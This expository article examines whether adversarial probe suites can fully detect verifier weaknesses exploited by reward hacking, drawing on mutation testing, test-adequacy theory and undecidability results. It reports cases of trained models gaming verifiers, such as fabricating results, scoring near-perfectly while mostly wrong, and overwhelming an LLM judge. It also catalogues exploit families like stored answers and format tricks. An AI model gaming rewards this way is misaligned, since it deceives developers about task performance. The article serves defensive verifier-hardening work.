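# How complete can an adversarial probe suite for reward hacking ever be?

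## What a probe suite is and what "complete" could mean

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system earns reward without doing the task its developers intended. It arises in reinforcement learning, where a model produces outputs, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. An adversarial probe suite is one defence against it. The suite is a finite collection of deliberately wrong submissions that developers run through the scoring program before training starts, to check that the program rejects them all. Software engineers have long done something similar, planting faults in a program to see whether their tests catch them. It is an open question how well a clean result predicts the cheating that a model will later discover, partly because people can mean several things when they call a suite complete.

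### How a verifier turns outputs into reward

The verifier is the program that checks an output and assigns the reward. It is usually ordinary code but sometimes a second model. For a mathematics problem, it might extract the final answer and compare it with an answer key. For a programming task, it runs the submitted code against tests, each pairing an input with the expected result. The model being trained is called the policy because it is treated as a rule for producing outputs.

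*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, describes the common arrangement. The policy writes several responses to one prompt, the verifier gives each a reward of 1 or 0, and the training algorithm compares each reward with the others in the group. In the widely used algorithm GRPO (group relative policy optimization), response *i* with reward *r*ᵢ gets the "advantage"

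*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes a response more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose the policy writes eight responses, all wrong, and the verifier accepts one by mistake. The mean reward is 1/8 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so GRPO gives the accepted response an advantage of about +2.65 and the other seven about −0.38. A correct response in its place would have received the same +2.65, so GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, as Gupta and Joshi point out.

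A false positive is a wrong output that the verifier accepts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) writes this as *A*(*c*) = 1 and *T*(*c*) = 0, meaning that the verifier accepts completion *c* but *c* is incorrect. A reward hack is an output or course of action that earns reward this way without doing the intended task. An exploit is the weakness it relies on, in the verifier or the surrounding environment. In Ray's examples, a mathematics verifier accepts the first number that appears anywhere in a response, and a code verifier treats printed text as evidence that a function works. The policy doesn't need to read the verifier's source code to benefit, because repeated reward is enough feedback.

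Such errors do little damage on a benchmark, where a verifier that accepts one wrong answer in a thousand adds at most a tenth of a percentage point to a model's score. In training, the error rate can rise as the model learns to produce the wrong answers that the verifier accepts. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) rigged an arithmetic verifier to accept any output containing a chosen word. When the word was "python", false positives were very rare at first, but the model began writing code-like text and making up the result, and its true accuracy fell to nearly zero. *Reward Under Attack* reports a similar outcome without rigging. A model trained against a step-by-step grader of mathematical reasoning earned almost perfect scores while getting less than 4% of the mathematics right.

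Verifiers can also err the other way and reject correct work. These false negatives slow learning, but they don't reward the policy for doing the wrong thing. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measures this asymmetry on one task, in which small models explained the verdicts of executable rule sets. Damage rose 2.3 times more steeply with error when the verifier accepted too much than when it rejected too much. The models were all the same size and trained with one recipe, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than the exact figure.

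### Mutation testing on a four-line function

Software testers have long had a related worry, that passing tests are reassuring only if they would have failed on a faulty program. Mutation testing checks this directly. The standard survey, *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing* (Jia and Harman, 2011), traces the method to a 1971 student paper by Richard Lipton. The tester makes copies of a working program, puts one small fault into each, and runs the tests on every copy. The faulty copies are called mutants, and the rules that produce them are called mutation operators. A test suite kills a mutant if it rejects it, and otherwise the mutant survives.

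Take a function that returns the larger of two numbers:

```
def larger(a, b):
    if a > b:
        return a
    return b
```

It has three tests: `larger(5, 3)` should give 5, `larger(2, 7)` should give 7, and `larger(4, 4)` should give 4. Changing the condition on the second line produces four mutants. All four changes belong to a five-operator set that testers usually treat as the minimum standard, according to *Mutation Testing Advances* (Papadakis, Kintis and colleagues, 2017).

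| Mutant | New condition | Result for (5, 3) | Result for (2, 7) | Result for (4, 4) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `a < b` | 3 | 2 | 4 | killed |
| 2 | always true | 5 | 2 | 4 | killed |
| 3 | `abs(a) > b` | 5 | 7 | 4 | survives |
| 4 | `a >= b` | 5 | 7 | 4 | survives |

Mutants 3 and 4 survive for different reasons. Mutant 3 wrongly returns −9 when given −9 and 3, but the tests are too weak to expose this because none of them uses a negative number. Mutant 4 differs from the original only in which number it returns when the two are equal, so no test could kill it. Testers call this an equivalent mutant and leave it out of the count.

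The mutation score is the share of non-equivalent mutants that the tests kill. Here the tests kill two out of three, or 67%. Counting mutant 4, which is equivalent, would give a misleading 50%. Adding a fourth test, `larger(-9, 3)`, raises the score to 100%.

Sorting real survivors from equivalent mutants is the laborious part. No algorithm can do it in every case, because whether two programs always behave alike is undecidable, so a person often has to check. A mutant can also survive because the original program has a bug. In an example from the textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007), a test that should have killed a mutant didn't, because the original program gave the same wrong output. One of the textbook's authors had been using that program regularly and believed it was correct.

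### From mutants to probes

The same function can be used as a training task. The prompt asks for code that returns the larger of two numbers, and the verifier runs the three original tests. A policy could earn full reward without computing the maximum, by submitting a function that returns 5, 7 and 4 for the three tested pairs and 0 for everything else.

A developer can produce that submission on purpose by replacing the computation in a correct solution with stored answers. A rule that turns an honest submission into a cheating one is a hack transformation, and the submission it produces is a probe. Applying one transformation to a hundred correct solutions gives a hundred probes. Hacks that rely on the same kind of weakness form a hack family. Stored answers are one family, and text that imitates the expected format is another. These terms correspond closely to those used in mutation testing.

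| Mutation testing | Testing a verifier |
|---|---|
| Original program | Correct solution, or an honest run of the task |
| Test suite | Verifier |
| Mutation operator | Hack transformation |
| Mutant | Probe |
| Killed mutant | Probe that the verifier rejects |
| Surviving mutant | Accepted hack, a false positive |
| Equivalent mutant | Altered solution that is still correct |

Abrich (2026) uses this correspondence explicitly in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*. AppWorld is a benchmark in which agents operate simulated everyday apps. One of its tasks is to request payment from each coworker who still owes a share of a dinner, and the correct run sends three requests. Abrich repeated the last step, so that one coworker received the same request twice, and the verifier still passed the run. It matched each new request to a coworker who owed money but did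 not count the requests. Three published training methods that compute their rewards from AppWorld's tests would give this run the same reward as the correct one.

Equivalent mutants reappear here. Abrich repeated the final write in 48 AppWorld tasks, and the verifiers passed 39 of the altered runs. A separate check of the stored data confirmed an unwanted extra record in only 6 of the 39. In the other 33, the repeated write had added no counted change, and Abrich left them unconfirmed instead of calling them exploits. In *Measuring the Checker*, an analysis of verifiers for graphics-processor code, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) solve this problem with a stricter rule. They count a planted fault in their score only after they have found a valid input on which it fails.

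A mutation score measures how well tests catch a given set of mutants. Likewise, a run of a probe suite measures how well a verifier rejects a given set of probes, so a verifier that rejects them all gets a perfect score even if the probes are poorly chosen. The score can't show whether the suite is complete, because that depends on whether it contains the right probes. The *Fault-Based Testing* chapter makes the same point about software, where every inference from planted faults depends on the quality of the fault model, meaning the tester's picture of what can go wrong. Software testers therefore rely on the coupling effect, the hypothesis that tests which catch all simple faults also catch most complex ones.

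The two kinds of fault also behave differently over time. Mutant 3 will always fail the fourth test. The stored-answer submission fails it too at first, but if the policy can see the tests, it can store a fourth answer and pass.

### Two open tools

Probe suites in practice are often small. *rewardprobe*, an open-source Python package, has a quick check that runs 30 fixed probes from 6 families in less than a second on an ordinary processor. The probes include empty strings, formatting tricks, inputs that confuse the code that extracts the answer, and wrong answers in the right format. In the package's sample report, the reward function passes 28 of the 30 probes. The most serious finding is that it gives full marks when the correct answer appears in the reasoning section, even if the answer field contains a wrong one.

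The package has a second mode, in which a language model writes completions in different styles and the tool lists the reward each style earns. In the sample scoreboard, a perfect response scores 1.00, a shortcut that skips the computation scores 0.71, and a correct answer without the expected formatting scores 0.07. A policy trained on that reward would earn more by skipping the computation than by answering correctly in the wrong format. According to the documentation, a clean report means only that the tool found none of the listed patterns, and "the nastiest reward hacks are novel and environment-specific."

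A second tool, *envfuzz*, by the developer hinanohart, is meant as a last gate before someone publishes a training environment. It runs scripted policies through the environment, among them one that answers correctly, one that answers wrongly in good faith, and one that does nothing. It then tries four classes of attack:

- stopping early, or handing in empty work
- earning credit for format alone
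- letting keywords or length outweigh correctness
- using information or trust that the environment exposes

If any attack inflates the reward, the gate blocks publication. The tool makes no mistakes on its twelve built-in test environments, seven of which are hackable by design. But hinanohart built those environments to exercise the same four attack classes, so the result shows that the tool works as intended and does not estimate what it would miss elsewhere.

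The documentation describes *envfuzz* as a falsifier of hackability and "not a prover of safety." One accepted probe shows that the verifier is hackable, but a clean run establishes only that there is "no exploit in this catalog." hinanohart lists attackers that learn and hacking that emerges during training as outside the tool's scope.

### Three meanings of "complete"

A probe covers a weakness if every verifier with that weakness would accept the probe, revealing the weakness to the developer. A complete suite covers every weakness of some kind, and the argument is about which kind it should have to cover.

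In the most modest sense, a suite is complete for a catalogue if it has probes for every known hack family. Developers can reach this goal and check that they have. But people choose what goes in the catalogue, and their choices differ. *rewardprobe* has six families and *envfuzz* has four attack classes, while Ray lists eleven classes of bug across mathematics, tool calls and code. A suite that covers today's list also becomes incomplete when somebody publishes a new kind of hack.

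Completeness for a verifier is a far more demanding standard. It requires the suite to cover every wrong output that the verifier would accept, and the set of such outputs can be endless. Du and colleagues describe a task whose correct output is a long list of numbers averaging 2.5 millionths, with a verifier that tolerates errors of a hundredth. A program that returns only zeros passes, and so does one that returns any positive numbers below a hundredth. A suite can't list all these outputs, though a single probe may be enough to reveal the weakness they share.

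A developer about to pay for a training run needs to know whether the suite is complete for a policy, meaning that it covers every exploit that this policy, trained for this long against this verifier, will find. This is narrower than completeness for a verifier, because a policy tries only some of the outputs it could in principle produce. Gupta and Joshi define a systematic false positive as exploitable only when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. A suite that is complete for a policy may not need to cover Abrich's duplicate payment request. The duplicate earns exactly what the correct run earns, so the reward does not push a policy that already does the task towards it. Abrich trained no policy, and whether one would learn to send duplicate requests is unknown.

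The answers can therefore differ for the same suite. Covering everything the verifier wrongly accepts would also cover everything the policy finds, provided the policy cannot alter the verifier itself. Covering the catalogue guarantees neither. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, tests its verifier on altered versions of correct action sequences, some still valid and some deliberately broken. When the developers used an early version of that verifier as a reward, the agent learned to fill its actions with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the language model acting as judge and led it to accept wrong results. This trick differs in kind from altering a step in a correct sequence. The developers stopped it by adding a check on style, but only after they had seen it.

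A suite that misses whole families of exploits may still be sufficient for a weak policy that never finds them, but the same suite with the same verifier may fail for a stronger policy.

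## What a finite set of tests can prove

A verifier is a program that checks outputs, so running probes through it is ordinary software testing. Each probe is a test input, and the expected result is always "reject". Computer scientists have studied what such tests can prove since the 1970s. Edsger Dijkstra claimed in 1972 that testing can reveal bugs but can never show that none are left. That is true of programs in general, but for some restricted classes of programs, a few tests are enough to establish whether a program is correct.

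### Reliable and valid criteria

Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, proved that a properly structured test can show that a program has no errors. Their theorem concerns test adequacy criteria, which are rules that say when a set of tests is good enough. A criterion must have two properties:

- It is reliable if all the test sets that satisfy it give the same verdict, so that the program passes every one of them or fails every one.
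- It is valid if, whenever the program has an error, at least one test set that satisfies the criterion makes the program fail.

To prove this, suppose a criterion has both properties and the program passes one test set that satisfies it. If the program had an error, validity would mean that some test set satisfying the criterion makes it fail. Reliability would then mean that every such set makes it fail, including the one it passed. This is a contradiction, so the program has no error.

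A verifier that checks a function returning the larger of two numbers by running three known tests wrongly accepts a function that just stores the answers 5, 7 and 4. For this verifier, the criterion "contains at least one probe" is valid because a suite that satisfies it can include that function and expose the flaw. It is not reliable, because many other suites that satisfy it miss the flaw. The criterion "contains only empty submissions" is reliable because the verifier rejects them all, but it isn't valid because no such suite exposes the flaw. Even "contains a stored-answer probe" is unreliable, since the verifier correctly rejects a probe that stores only two of the three answers.

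Goodenough and Gerhart also used examples to show why a test can be unreliable even if it runs every statement, condition or path of a program. The `abs(a)` mutant of the same function has only two paths, and the three tests run both without exposing its fault.

Weyuker and Ostrand (1980) re-examined the theory in *Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains*. According to the survey *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy* by Zhu, Hall and May (1997), one of their objections was that every criterion is reliable, valid or both for any given program. If a criterion isn't valid, the program has an error but passes every test set that satisfies the criterion. Those test sets all give the same result, so the criterion is reliable. If the program has no errors, every criterion is trivially both reliable and valid. Whether a criterion is any good therefore depends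 on which errors the program contains, which the tester doesn't know. A criterion's reliability or validity can also change when a developer fixes one bug and leaves another.

Weyuker and Ostrand proposed looking instead for revealing subdomains, which are groups of inputs that the program handles either all correctly or all wrongly, so one test per group is enough. Developers who try one or two probes per hack family are hoping that each family is such a group. Sometimes it is, as when a verifier's error tolerance is far larger than the correct values. Stored answers are not a revealing subdomain, because the verifier accepts some and rejects others.

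### Why no procedure works for every verifier

Zhu and colleagues credit William Howden (1976) with showing that no computable criterion can guarantee both reliability and validity. One well-chosen probe is enough to show that a particular verifier has a false positive, and no probe is needed if it has none. The obstacle is finding that probe, or knowing that none exists, rather than the size of the test set.

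One way to see why uses the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Now pick any program M and build an odd verifier around it:

1. The verifier compares the response with the answer key and accepts it if it is correct.
2. If the response is wrong, the verifier runs M for as many steps as the response has characters.
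3. If M has stopped by then, the verifier accepts the response anyway. Otherwise it rejects it.

This verifier always reaches a verdict, and it has a false positive exactly when M eventually stops, because it then accepts a wrong response that is long enough. Suppose a procedure could take any verifier and produce a finite suite of probes such that a verifier that rejected every probe was guaranteed to have no false positives. If we ran the suite produced for this verifier, an accepted probe would show that M stops, and rejection of every probe would show that M never stops. The procedure would solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist.

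Nobody would write such a verifier for a real task. The proof shows that no method can generate a complete suite for every verifier, but a method could still work for a narrower class of verifiers.

### Weyuker's axioms

With the ideal out of reach, Elaine Weyuker asked in 1986 what any sensible notion of adequacy should satisfy. Zhu and colleagues describe her eleven axioms, of which four are basic:

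- Every program has an adequate finite test set.
- For at least one program, an adequate test set leaves out some inputs.
- Adding tests to an adequate set leaves it adequate.
- The empty set is never adequate.

The last axiom separates the adequacy of a probe suite from the correctness of the verifier. If a verifier happens to have no false positives, an empty probe suite misses nothing, but a developer who ran no probes has no reason to believe the verifier is sound.

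Under other axioms, two programs that behave alike may need different tests, and so may two programs with almost the same text. A suite that was adequate for a verifier may therefore become inadequate after a small edit to the verifier. Testing every component adequately also does not amount to testing the whole. Separate probes of the code that extracts an answer and the code that compares it with the key can miss a fault in how the two fit together.

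The axioms are too weak to determine which criterion to use. Richard Hamlet, and separately Stuart Zweben and John Gourlay, questioned their usefulness in 1989 because most criteria satisfy them equally well. The axioms did expose a flaw in the original definition of mutation adequacy, which required the program to be correct on the test set. Under that rule, adding a test that reveals a bug could make an adequate set inadequate.

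Zhu and Hall later treated adequacy as a number between 0 and 1. Under their axioms, every level below 1 has a finite test set that reaches it. However, an adequacy of 0.99 does not mean a 99% chance that no exploit remains, and the missing 0.01 may include a weakness that training then reinforces.

### Adequacy relative to a declared class

Timothy Budd and Dana Angluin distinguished two notions of correctness in 1982. In one, which Bergadano and Gunetti (1996) describe, the specification is itself a program, and the tester looks for evidence that the two programs are equivalent. The other, relative notion requires the tests to separate the program only from a declared set of neighbouring programs.

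The relative notion comes from mutation testing, and Budd, DeMillo and colleagues (1980), in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, state it precisely. Let *P* be the program, *f* the function it should compute, and Φ a set of programs close to *P*. A finite test set *D* is adequate relative to Φ if

1. *P*(*x*) = *f*(*x*) for every *x* in *D*, and
2. every program *Q* in Φ either computes the same function as *P* or gives a different result from *P* on some *x* in *D*.

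If *P* or some member of Φ is correct, passing these tests proves that *P* is correct. If *P* were incorrect, some *Q* in Φ would compute *f*. By condition 2, *D* would then contain an input on which *P* differs from *Q*, and therefore from *f*, which contradicts condition 1. The assumption that *P* is correct or close to a correct program is called the competent programmer hypothesis.

Budd and colleagues then proved that an automatic method for generating such tests would also decide whether *P* is equivalent to any given member of Φ, since one could run both programs on *D* and compare the outputs. Equivalence is undecidable in general, so testers have to choose Φ with care. The converse also holds if Φ is a finite list of programs that always stop. A tester who can decide equivalence can discard the equivalent neighbours, then try inputs on each of the others until an input makes its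 output differ from that of *P*.

Some classes need only a few tests. A decision table is a list of rules, each of which gives a yes, a no or a "don't care" for every condition, together with the actions to take. For a table with *m* rules and *n* conditions, Budd and colleagues showed that at most 2*nm* tests rule out every other table with the same conditions and actions. With 10 rules and 20 conditions, that is at most 400 tests instead of the 1,048,576 possible combinations. A single test is enough for one family of programs that only take lists apart and reassemble them, because if every piece of the input is different, the output shows where each piece came from.

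These results depend on their assumptions. The decision-table theorem requires that no two rules lead to the same actions, and Budd and colleagues give an example where it fails without that requirement. One table acts when conditions 1 and 3 agree, and another acts when conditions 2 and 4 agree. Eight tests, half of the sixteen possible inputs, catch every small change to the first table. Yet the two tables give the same result on all eight, because in each test the conditions agree in both pairs or in neither.

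Other methods also rely on assumptions about the errors a program can contain. In perturbation testing, as Zhu and colleagues describe it, the tester assumes that the error in a program's condition belongs to a *k*-dimensional vector space of functions, such as the linear functions of its variables. At most *k* test paths then suffice for that condition. Kilpeläinen and Mannila, in *Generation of test cases for simple Prolog programs*, produce complete test sets by assuming that a program contains only errors from a stated class. Bernot (1992), in *A Theory of Test Selection from Formal Specifications*, gives the general rule that the size of the test set depends on the strength of the hypotheses.

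### The case of polynomials

Polynomials show most clearly how restricting the possible answers lets a finite set of tests prove more. Suppose the task is to simplify an algebraic expression in five variables, and the verifier must decide whether the policy's answer equals a reference polynomial. The two are equal exactly when their difference is the zero polynomial, so the verifier can evaluate the difference at some points and check whether each result is zero.

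Suppose the difference is a polynomial of total degree at most 10, meaning the exponents in any one term add up to no more than 10. With one variable, a non-zero polynomial of degree at most 10 has at most ten roots, so testing eleven different points shows with certainty whether the difference is zero. With five variables, a method that evaluates the polynomial at fixed points may need a grid of 11⁵ = 161,051 points.

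Random points do far better. If *P* is a non-zero polynomial of degree *d*, and the verifier draws the value of each variable independently and uniformly from a finite set *S*, then

Pr[*P*(*r*₁, …, *r*ₙ) = 0] ≤ *d* / |*S*|.

If the polynomial has degree 10 and each variable can take 1,000 values, a wrong answer passes at one random point with probability at most 10/1,000, or 1%. It passes at three independent random points with probability at most one in a million. The bound doesn't depend on the number of variables.

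Ziegler's lecture slides give a compact proof, by induction on the number of variables. With one variable, the bound follows from the fact that a non-zero polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* roots. With more, group the terms of *P* by powers of the last variable, *x*ₙ, and let *j* be the highest power that appears. Its coefficient is a non-zero polynomial in the other variables, with degree at most *d* − *j*. There are two ways for *P* to vanish at a random point:

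- The coefficient itself vanishes, which by induction has probability at most (*d* − *j*)/|*S*|.
- The coefficient doesn't vanish. What remains is a polynomial of degree *j* in *x*ₙ alone, which is zero for at most *j* values, so this adds at most *j*/|*S*|.

The sum is *d*/|*S*|.

This result, usually called the Schwartz-Zippel lemma, has roots in software testing. In *The Curious History of the Schwartz-Zippel Lemma*, Lipton (2009) recalls that he and Richard DeMillo published a version for software engineers in 1978. By his account, their bound was weaker, *dn*/|*S*|. In the example, it gives 5% for one point and one in 8,000 for three, so a few random points can still replace the grid of 161,051.

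One of the guarantee's two conditions is a limit on the degree. Without a limit, a policy could add the product (*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)…(*x* − 1,000) to its answer, and the verifier would miss the change because the product is zero at every point it might draw from the values 1 to 1,000. The verifier can enforce the limit by rejecting any answer whose written exponents are too large.

The policy must also be unable to predict the points. If the verifier always uses the same three, with first coordinates *a*, *b* and *c*, the policy can add (*x* − *a*)(*x* − *b*)(*x* − *c*) to the correct answer and pass every time with a wrong answer of low degree. With fresh points for each response, ten million wrong answers would earn at most about ten accidental rewards, so training would have little to reinforce. Repeating a rewarded wrong answer would not help, because it would be tested at new points with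 the same one-in-a-million odds of passing.

*Spot checking polynomial identities* (2026) notes that programmers can recast a wide range of computations as polynomial identities, so the restriction to polynomials is also less limiting than it looks. The technique is common in zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

### What a probe suite can inherit

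A developer can get the same kind of guarantee for a probe suite by listing the faults the verifier might have. Suppose the list has *k* entries, such as "reads the first number in the response instead of the final answer" or "checks who received a payment request but not how many". For each entry, the developer writes down the faulty verifier it describes and finds one wrong submission that this verifier would accept, to use as a probe. If the real verifier behaves either like the correct one or like one of the *k* faulty ones, and it rejects all *k* probes, then it is correct. This is the relative adequacy argument applied to verifiers instead of programs.

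So a test suite can be complete relative to a declared fault class, and often a small suite is enough. But passing every test doesn't show that the declared class was wide enough. In the polynomial case, the verifier can reject answers outside the class, but nobody can limit developers to the mistakes on a list. *Fault-Based Testing* therefore makes its guarantee conditional on both the competent programmer hypothesis and the coupling effect.

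The competent programmer hypothesis is more plausible for the verifier than for the policy's work. The verifier's author was trying to write a correct check, so the verifier is probably close to correct. A function that returns 5, 7 and 4 from storage makes no attempt at the task, and a verifier whose tests catch only near misses can fail badly against a policy that writes such functions.

### The finite-rulebook theorem

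In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) proved that, for programs in general, a developer cannot avoid declaring a class by writing a list of rules, however long. In the theorem, an AI assistant submits programs and a gatekeeper decides which may run. The programs can express any computation and have no time limit. One rule is that a program must never perform a certain operation.

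A rulebook here is a finite piece of code with a checking procedure that always stops. It certifies a program if some finite piece of evidence, called a certificate, passes the check. The gatekeeper may read the program and search for certificates with no time limit.

A violation is easy to certify by giving the number of steps after which the program performs the forbidden operation, which the gatekeeper can check by running the program that far. But no rulebook can certify all safe programs and no unsafe ones. To see why, take a program that simulates some machine and performs the forbidden operation if and only if the machine stops. This program is safe exactly when the machine runs forever. With such a rulebook, we could simulate the machine while searching for a certificate that the program is safe. The simulation would end if the machine stops, and the search would succeed if it never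 does. This would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Pérez-Acle also considers the rule that a program must eventually answer every request. In general, no finite record can certify that a program follows or breaks this rule, because answering one request doesn't show that it will answer the next, and a request that is still unanswered may be answered later.

Probing a verifier has the same asymmetry as the forbidden operation, provided that developers can recognise a wrong output. One accepted probe proves that the verifier is hackable, but for verifiers in general, no method that relies on finite evidence can certify every verifier that is unhackable.

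The theorem also shows how to construct, for any rulebook that never certifies an unsafe program, a safe program of about the rulebook's length that it fails to certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. The rulebook can't certify this program without certifying an unsafe one, so the program never finds a certificate and never performs the operation. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple certifiers. Each was between 938 and 949 characters longer than its certifier, and none performed the operation within 100,000 steps.

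In this construction, the rulebook misses a safe program, which is a false negative. The theorem doesn't force a gatekeeper to admit anything unsafe. Pérez-Acle shows that a gatekeeper can meet its requirements whenever some checkable list contains every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. The eBPF verifier, a working example, screens extensions to an operating system's kernel. It admits only programs it can prove safe and rejects some harmless ones.

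The equivalent in training is to reward only submissions that come with a machine-checked proof that they meet the specification. This would produce more false negatives, since correct work without a proof would get no reward. The proof would still cover only the written specification, and a policy could exploit any gap between the specification and what the developers wanted.

Pérez-Acle also notes that the results apply only to checkers that must be right about every program, not to sound ones that may decline to give a verdict. Nor do the results show how common the difficult programs are. In 2.2 million randomly generated programs, only 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, which had 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, a 32-step test missed 0.2%, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

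The problem is therefore rare among random programs but certain for a program written to defeat the checker. A policy in training fits neither case, because it repeats whatever earned reward instead of sampling at random, and it need not construct programs that refer to their own checker. The theorem doesn't estimate how likely training is to find a weakness, which is a question for the theory of optimisation.

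### Bounded outputs and bounded compute

Real tasks are finite, however. A response has a maximum length, so there are finitely many possible outputs, and a sandbox stops a submitted program after a set time, so every check ends. The halting problem therefore doesn't prevent a developer from running every output through the verifier, at least in principle.

For small tasks, a probe suite can be complete. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 and the verifier reads only the answer field, 999 probes cover every wrong answer to a given problem. The verifier's own tests can be exhaustive too. A function that compares two 8-bit integers has 65,536 possible inputs, and a verifier can try them all. A lookup table that passed every test would be a correct solution, though a clumsy one.

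Testing every case soon becomes infeasible. Two 32-bit integers have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, which would take 585 years to check at a billion per second. A free-text response of only ten tokens (words or word fragments), drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, can take 10⁵⁰ forms.

With a time limit of *T* steps, the gatekeeper can find out whether a program performs a forbidden operation within the limit by running it for *T* steps. Pérez-Acle proved that no gatekeeper that is always right can be much faster on every program. The proof uses a program that runs the gatekeeper on itself and then does the opposite of the verdict, so any verdict that arrives early enough is wrong. In a test of eight gatekeepers, each facing a program written to defeat it, only the one that ran the program for the whole time limit was ever right. One that ran it for half the limit was wrong at all eight limits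 tried, from 8 to 1,024 steps.

Verifiers for programming tasks usually run the submission anyway, so the computation needed for a single run is acceptable. A monitor can establish exactly whether a given submission touched a protected file before its time ran out. A probe suite has to establish whether any possible submission would earn reward wrongly, which multiplies the computation for one run by the number of possible submissions.

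An exhaustive check must also include everything the policy can do. If an agent can write files as well as fill in an answer, there are far more than 1,000 possible submissions, and 999 clean probes of the answer field don't cover a run that overwrites the answer key.

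## The coupling effect in software and whether it carries over to reward hacks

Software testers can't plant every possible fault in a program, so they plant simple ones and rely on the coupling effect, which is that tests that catch simple faults also tend to catch complex ones. If the same held for reward hacks, a verifier that rejected a modest set of simple probes would also reject most of the elaborate hacks that nobody had thought to include. Experiments on software support the coupling effect well, but they deal with faults that arise by accident, whereas training reinforces the hacks that get past the verifier.

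### Two hypotheses from 1978

In *Hints on Test Data Selection*, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) based mutation testing on the competent programmer hypothesis, that programs are usually close to correct, and on the coupling effect. The coupling effect is their claim that test data that can tell a correct program from every program with only a simple error "is so sensitive that it also implicitly distinguishes more complex errors."

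The competent programmer hypothesis lets testers ignore programs that look nothing like the intended one, and the coupling effect lets them ignore combinations of faults, which far outnumber single faults. *Hints on Test Data Selection* describes the coupling effect as an empirical principle with no hope of a proof.

A. J. Offutt stated the coupling effect more precisely in 1992. According to Liu's notes on *Investigations of the Software Testing Coupling Effect*, Offutt called a fault simple if a single change to one source statement can fix it, and complex otherwise. Anyone can construct complex faults that escape the tests for simple ones, so Offutt made the claim probabilistic: tests that detect all simple faults "will detect a high percentage of the complex faults." *Mutation Testing Theory*, an introduction to the field, also gives a second version, the mutation coupling effect, which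 applies the same claim to mutants with one change and mutants with several. This version is easier to check because software can generate thousands of complex mutants, but evidence for it doesn't automatically extend to faults that no mutation operator produces.

A complex fault can escape testing when one of its component faults hides another, which testers call fault masking. For example, a function should add 3 to its input and then double the result. One mutant multiplies by 3 instead of adding it, and another adds 2 at the end instead of doubling.

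| Input | Correct output | First change only | Second change only | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14 | 24 | 9 | 14 |
| 5 | 16 | 30 | 10 | 17 |

A test with the input 4 kills each mutant separately, but the function that contains both changes passes it. The two errors cancel only at 4, so a test with any other input catches the pair. Testers who rely on the coupling effect assume that faults seldom cancel on every test.

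### Experiments on combined mutants

The usual experiment starts with a set of tests that kills every non-equivalent single-change mutant. The experimenter then combines changes at random, because 10,000 mutants make about 50 million pairs and trying every combination is impractical. The experimenter runs the same tests on these combinations and removes equivalent mutants from the survivors by hand.

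DeMillo and colleagues selected more than 22,000 mutants of Fortran programs, each with several changes, and their tests killed all of them. Later experiments by Lipton and Sayward, and by Offutt, gave similar results. *The Theory of Composite Faults* (Gopinath, Jensen and Groce, 2017) reports that tests for single changes killed up to 99% of the mutants with two changes and 99% of a sample with three.

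An example from Budd and colleagues helps explain why tests for small faults catch larger ones. A program that computes standard deviations lacks a pair of parentheses, so it divides a quantity *X* by *N* and then subtracts 1, instead of dividing *X* by *N* − 1. To kill a small mutant, the tester has to look for unusual data that make the result zero, and this search also exposes the missing parentheses. If the tester tries identical observations, the result should be zero, but the program returns 1. If the tester finds data on which the program does return zero, the correct result is above 1.

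The coupling effect has been proved for some restricted classes of programs. In the decision-table result, tests that catch every small change to a suitable table also rule out all other tables. Budd and colleagues proved that, for a class of recursive Lisp programs, tests that eliminate a finite set of mutants also eliminate an infinite set of alternatives. Gopinath and colleagues credit Kapoor with a proof for logical faults. They also credit Morell with showing that no general algorithm can identify fault coupling.

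### How Tai Wah's chain of functions

K. S. How Tai Wah developed a theory of why masking should be rare. As Gopinath and colleagues describe it, the theory treats a program as a chain of *q* functions, each passing its output to the next. Each function's inputs and outputs come from the same set of *n* values. A fault replaces one function with another, and all replacements are equally likely. The theory applies only when *q* is small compared with *n*.

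Suppose an early fault produces a wrong value. A later faulty function turns it back into the right one with a probability of about 1/*n*. One test therefore misses about one double fault in *n*, and two tests miss about one in *n*². Any correct functions after the last fault give the wrong value further chances to merge with the right one, so How Tai Wah put the chance of survival at (*k* + 1)/*n* when *k* correct functions follow. Summing over all the places where the last fault could be gives the expected number of multiple faults that survive *r* tests:

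(1/*n*ʳ) × Σ (2ᵖ⁻¹ − 1)(*q* − *p* + 1)ʳ, for *p* from 1 to *q*.

Here *p* is the position of the last fault, and 2ᵖ⁻¹ − 1 counts the ways to have at least one earlier fault. In a chain of ten functions, there are 1,013 ways to have two or more faults. If *n* is 256, the formula gives about 7.7 survivors after one test and 0.09 after two.

How Tai Wah also found that coupling weakens as the chain of functions grows, and becomes unreliable when their number approaches *n*. Trimming a test suite is harmful too. A suite in which each test catches many faults guards against masking better than one in which each test catches a single fault.

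Gopinath and colleagues object that real functions seldom have as many possible outputs as inputs. They also reject the assumption that all replacements are equally likely. A programmer writing a sorting routine may get a detail wrong but is unlikely to write a random shuffle instead, even though both take a list and return a list. Some pairs of faults also can't be split between two functions in a chain.

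### The composite fault hypothesis

Gopinath and colleagues address a narrower question. Their composite fault hypothesis is that if a test catches a fault when that fault occurs alone, it will, with high probability, still catch it when a second fault is present.

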